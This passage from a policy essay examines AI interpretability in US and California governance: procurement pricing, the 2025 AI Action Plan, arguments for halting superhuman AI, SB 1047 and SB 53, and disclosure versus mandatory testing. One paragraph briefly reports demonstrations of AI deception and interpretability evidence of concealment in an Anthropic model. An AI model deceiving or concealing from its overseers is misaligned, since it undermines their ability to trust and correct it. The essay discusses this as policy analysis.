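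The buying rule would make interpretability worth money to vendors, because the memo suggests counting a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost. Suppose an agency receives a $10 million bid for an opaque system and an $11 million bid for one that the vendor can partly explain. If the agency adds $2 million to the opaque bid for unforeseeable failures, the explainable system wins. The extra $1 million is well spent if the explanation prevents more than that in losses. Otherwise, the agency has paid it for reassurance. To tell the difference, the agency would need a sound way to rank systems by how well people understand them, which the fellow admits is currently difficult to define. None of the three proposals would let a bad finding block a deployment.

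The Trump administration took a similar view in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes models hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. It recommends research on interpretability, human control of AI and resistance to attack, partly so that the government can use AI more fully in such work.

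The Federation's memo doesn't mention the Action Plan and was probably written before it. Both call for the next national research plan to prioritize interpretability, but that doesn't show that the memo influenced the White House. The memo notes that the government's 2019 research plan and the 2021 commission had raised many of the same problems. The Action Plan made its claim while promoting faster adoption, which the administration already favored.

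Funding for interpretability research may not have followed quickly. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that January, lists up to $100 million for remotely operated laboratories and $75 million from the National Science Foundation for open scientific models. It repeats the advice on interpretability without listing a new program or budget for it, although a short briefing may leave things out.

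Observers drew opposite conclusions from the plan's short passage on interpretability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan* counts it among the policies that increase oversight, while *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, lists interpretability among the subjects the plan overlooks. The plan does address interpretability, but it only supports research and doesn't require anyone to act on the findings. Support for interpretability is easy to agree on partly because it involves no such requirement. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) observes that policymakers and the public tend to assume interpretability would be good, while experts dispute its value.

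### Ignorance as a reason to stop

Campaigners who want to halt the race to build superhuman AI use the same admission to argue for restraint. If Anyone Builds It is the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think such an AI would probably kill everyone. It cites the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who have all acknowledged that people don't understand current models well. Such an admission is fairly strong evidence, since a company selling a model has little to gain by inventing it.

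Even an interpretability success can support the campaigners' case. In late 2024 the research lab Transluce investigated why a small language model thought 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Some of the most active parts of the model were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, and 9/11 comes after 9/9 on a calendar. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model got the answer right. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but pointed out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program written by a person. He and Soares guess that interpretability research is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be.

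That guess predates the tools that turn activations into text, and nobody has a good way to measure such a distance. Yudkowsky and Soares do not oppose the research, and once urged a foundation to spend a billion dollars on it if it could find a way. They and the Federation's fellow agree that understanding of AI lags far behind its abilities and that somebody should pay to close the gap. They disagree about what to do in the meantime, because the fellow mainly fears losing to rivals, while Yudkowsky and Soares fear the technology itself.

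Opponents of AI regulation also cite how little is known about AI safety. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports that Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that "the science surrounding AI safety is still in its infancy". So opponents have argued both that the science has succeeded and that it has barely begun. Lofgren's view is much closer to the truth, and it's a fair objection to a law that prescribes a particular test. It is a weaker objection to a law that asks developers to take reasonable care, because people can be careful with things they don't understand, for instance by using them less.

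Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* treats talk of black boxes as part of the AI industry's myth-making. If that's right, admitting ignorance about how a product works may make it sound more powerful instead of making buyers cautious.

Published evidence of misbehavior has probably helped advocates of restriction more than interpretability has. Charbel-Raphaël considers alarming demonstrations of deception "tremendously valuable", but notes that the first major ones came from behavioral work. Anthropic's interpretability evidence of concealment in Mythos Preview could also help those advocates. But Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that when Anthropic called in 2026 for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, it named recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as the danger. No government appears to have tightened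 a rule because of something researchers found inside a model.

### Publishing safety information instead of passing tests

Developers often propose publishing their safety practices and letting others judge them. In 2025, Amodei preferred this approach to mandatory scans, and California's lawmakers moved from a duty of care to disclosure.

Anthropic had asked for a change in that direction in 2024, when it objected to what it called "broad pre-harm enforcement" in SB 1047 and proposed that each developer write its own safety plan. After the veto, the legislature passed a different bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The table compares these approaches with an executive order that President Trump signed in 2026.

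| Measure | What the developer must do | If its safety evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, before amendment | Give reasonable assurance against catastrophic harm | The state can act before any harm occurs |
| Anthropic's proposal | Write its own safety plan | It shares liability if a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and reports on its models | No penalty if it reports honestly and follows its framework |
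| Trump's 2026 order | Nothing, because evaluation is voluntary | No penalty |

Lawmakers weakened SB 53 further as it moved through the legislature. A California Assembly analysis lists simpler disclosure duties and a maximum penalty reduced from $10 million. The bill forbids false or misleading statements, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption is sensible, since researchers would otherwise be afraid to publish uncertain results. It also means that a developer who honestly puts too much faith in a clean interpretability scan can tell the public about it without breaking the law.

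The stronger bill, SB 1047, had already failed when SB 53 passed, so the realistic alternative to disclosure may have been no law rather than a stronger one. AI companies also opposed the weaker bill instead of welcoming disclosure as an easy way out. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reports that the industry kept lobbying against it but changed its complaints.

There is also a good case for starting with disclosure. Britain's chief scientific adviser told the Lords inquiry that AI had no tests comparable even to the first stage of a drug trial. A law that required today's interpretability scans might lock in bad methods. But a testing law need not require interpretability. The Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor points out in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* that many of the most effective safety techniques, such as filtering a model's responses, don't involve examining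 its internals.

Disclosure prevents harm only if the developer finds a fault, reports it clearly, and someone with the power to act responds. Suppose the chances of these are 50%, 80% and 25%:

0.50 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 10% of faulty models stopped

If a mandatory test catches 40% of faulty models but also blocks 10% of sound ones, then out of 100 models, 10 of them faulty, it stops four faulty models and nine sound ones. Disclosure stops one faulty model. The test is better if releasing a faulty model does more than three times as much damage as blocking a sound one. That may not be true of a customer service chatbot, but it almost certainly is of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. These numbers are invented, but the 25% is the one to worry about. Anthropic disclosed its unsettling finding about Opus 4.7, and nobody outside the company had the power to block the model's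 release.

Disclosure can also speed up deployment. Zoë Webster, then BT's director of data and AI, told the Lords inquiry that her company feared being held responsible for models when it didn't know what data had gone into them, how developers had tested them or what their limits were. She called these open questions "a limiting factor on adoption". A decent report from the developer could answer most of them without any white-box work, and would give companies better grounds for buying the model.

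The US government has gone further and made disclosure a way for AI developers to qualify for federal sales. An order Trump signed the same day as the Action Plan requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. According to the House committee's briefing, developers may meet the neutrality requirement by releasing information about a model, such as its evaluations. Neutrality is difficult to measure, so asking for evidence is a practical compromise. But developers get credit for publishing the evaluations, and an official still has to read them to find out whether the model is neutral.
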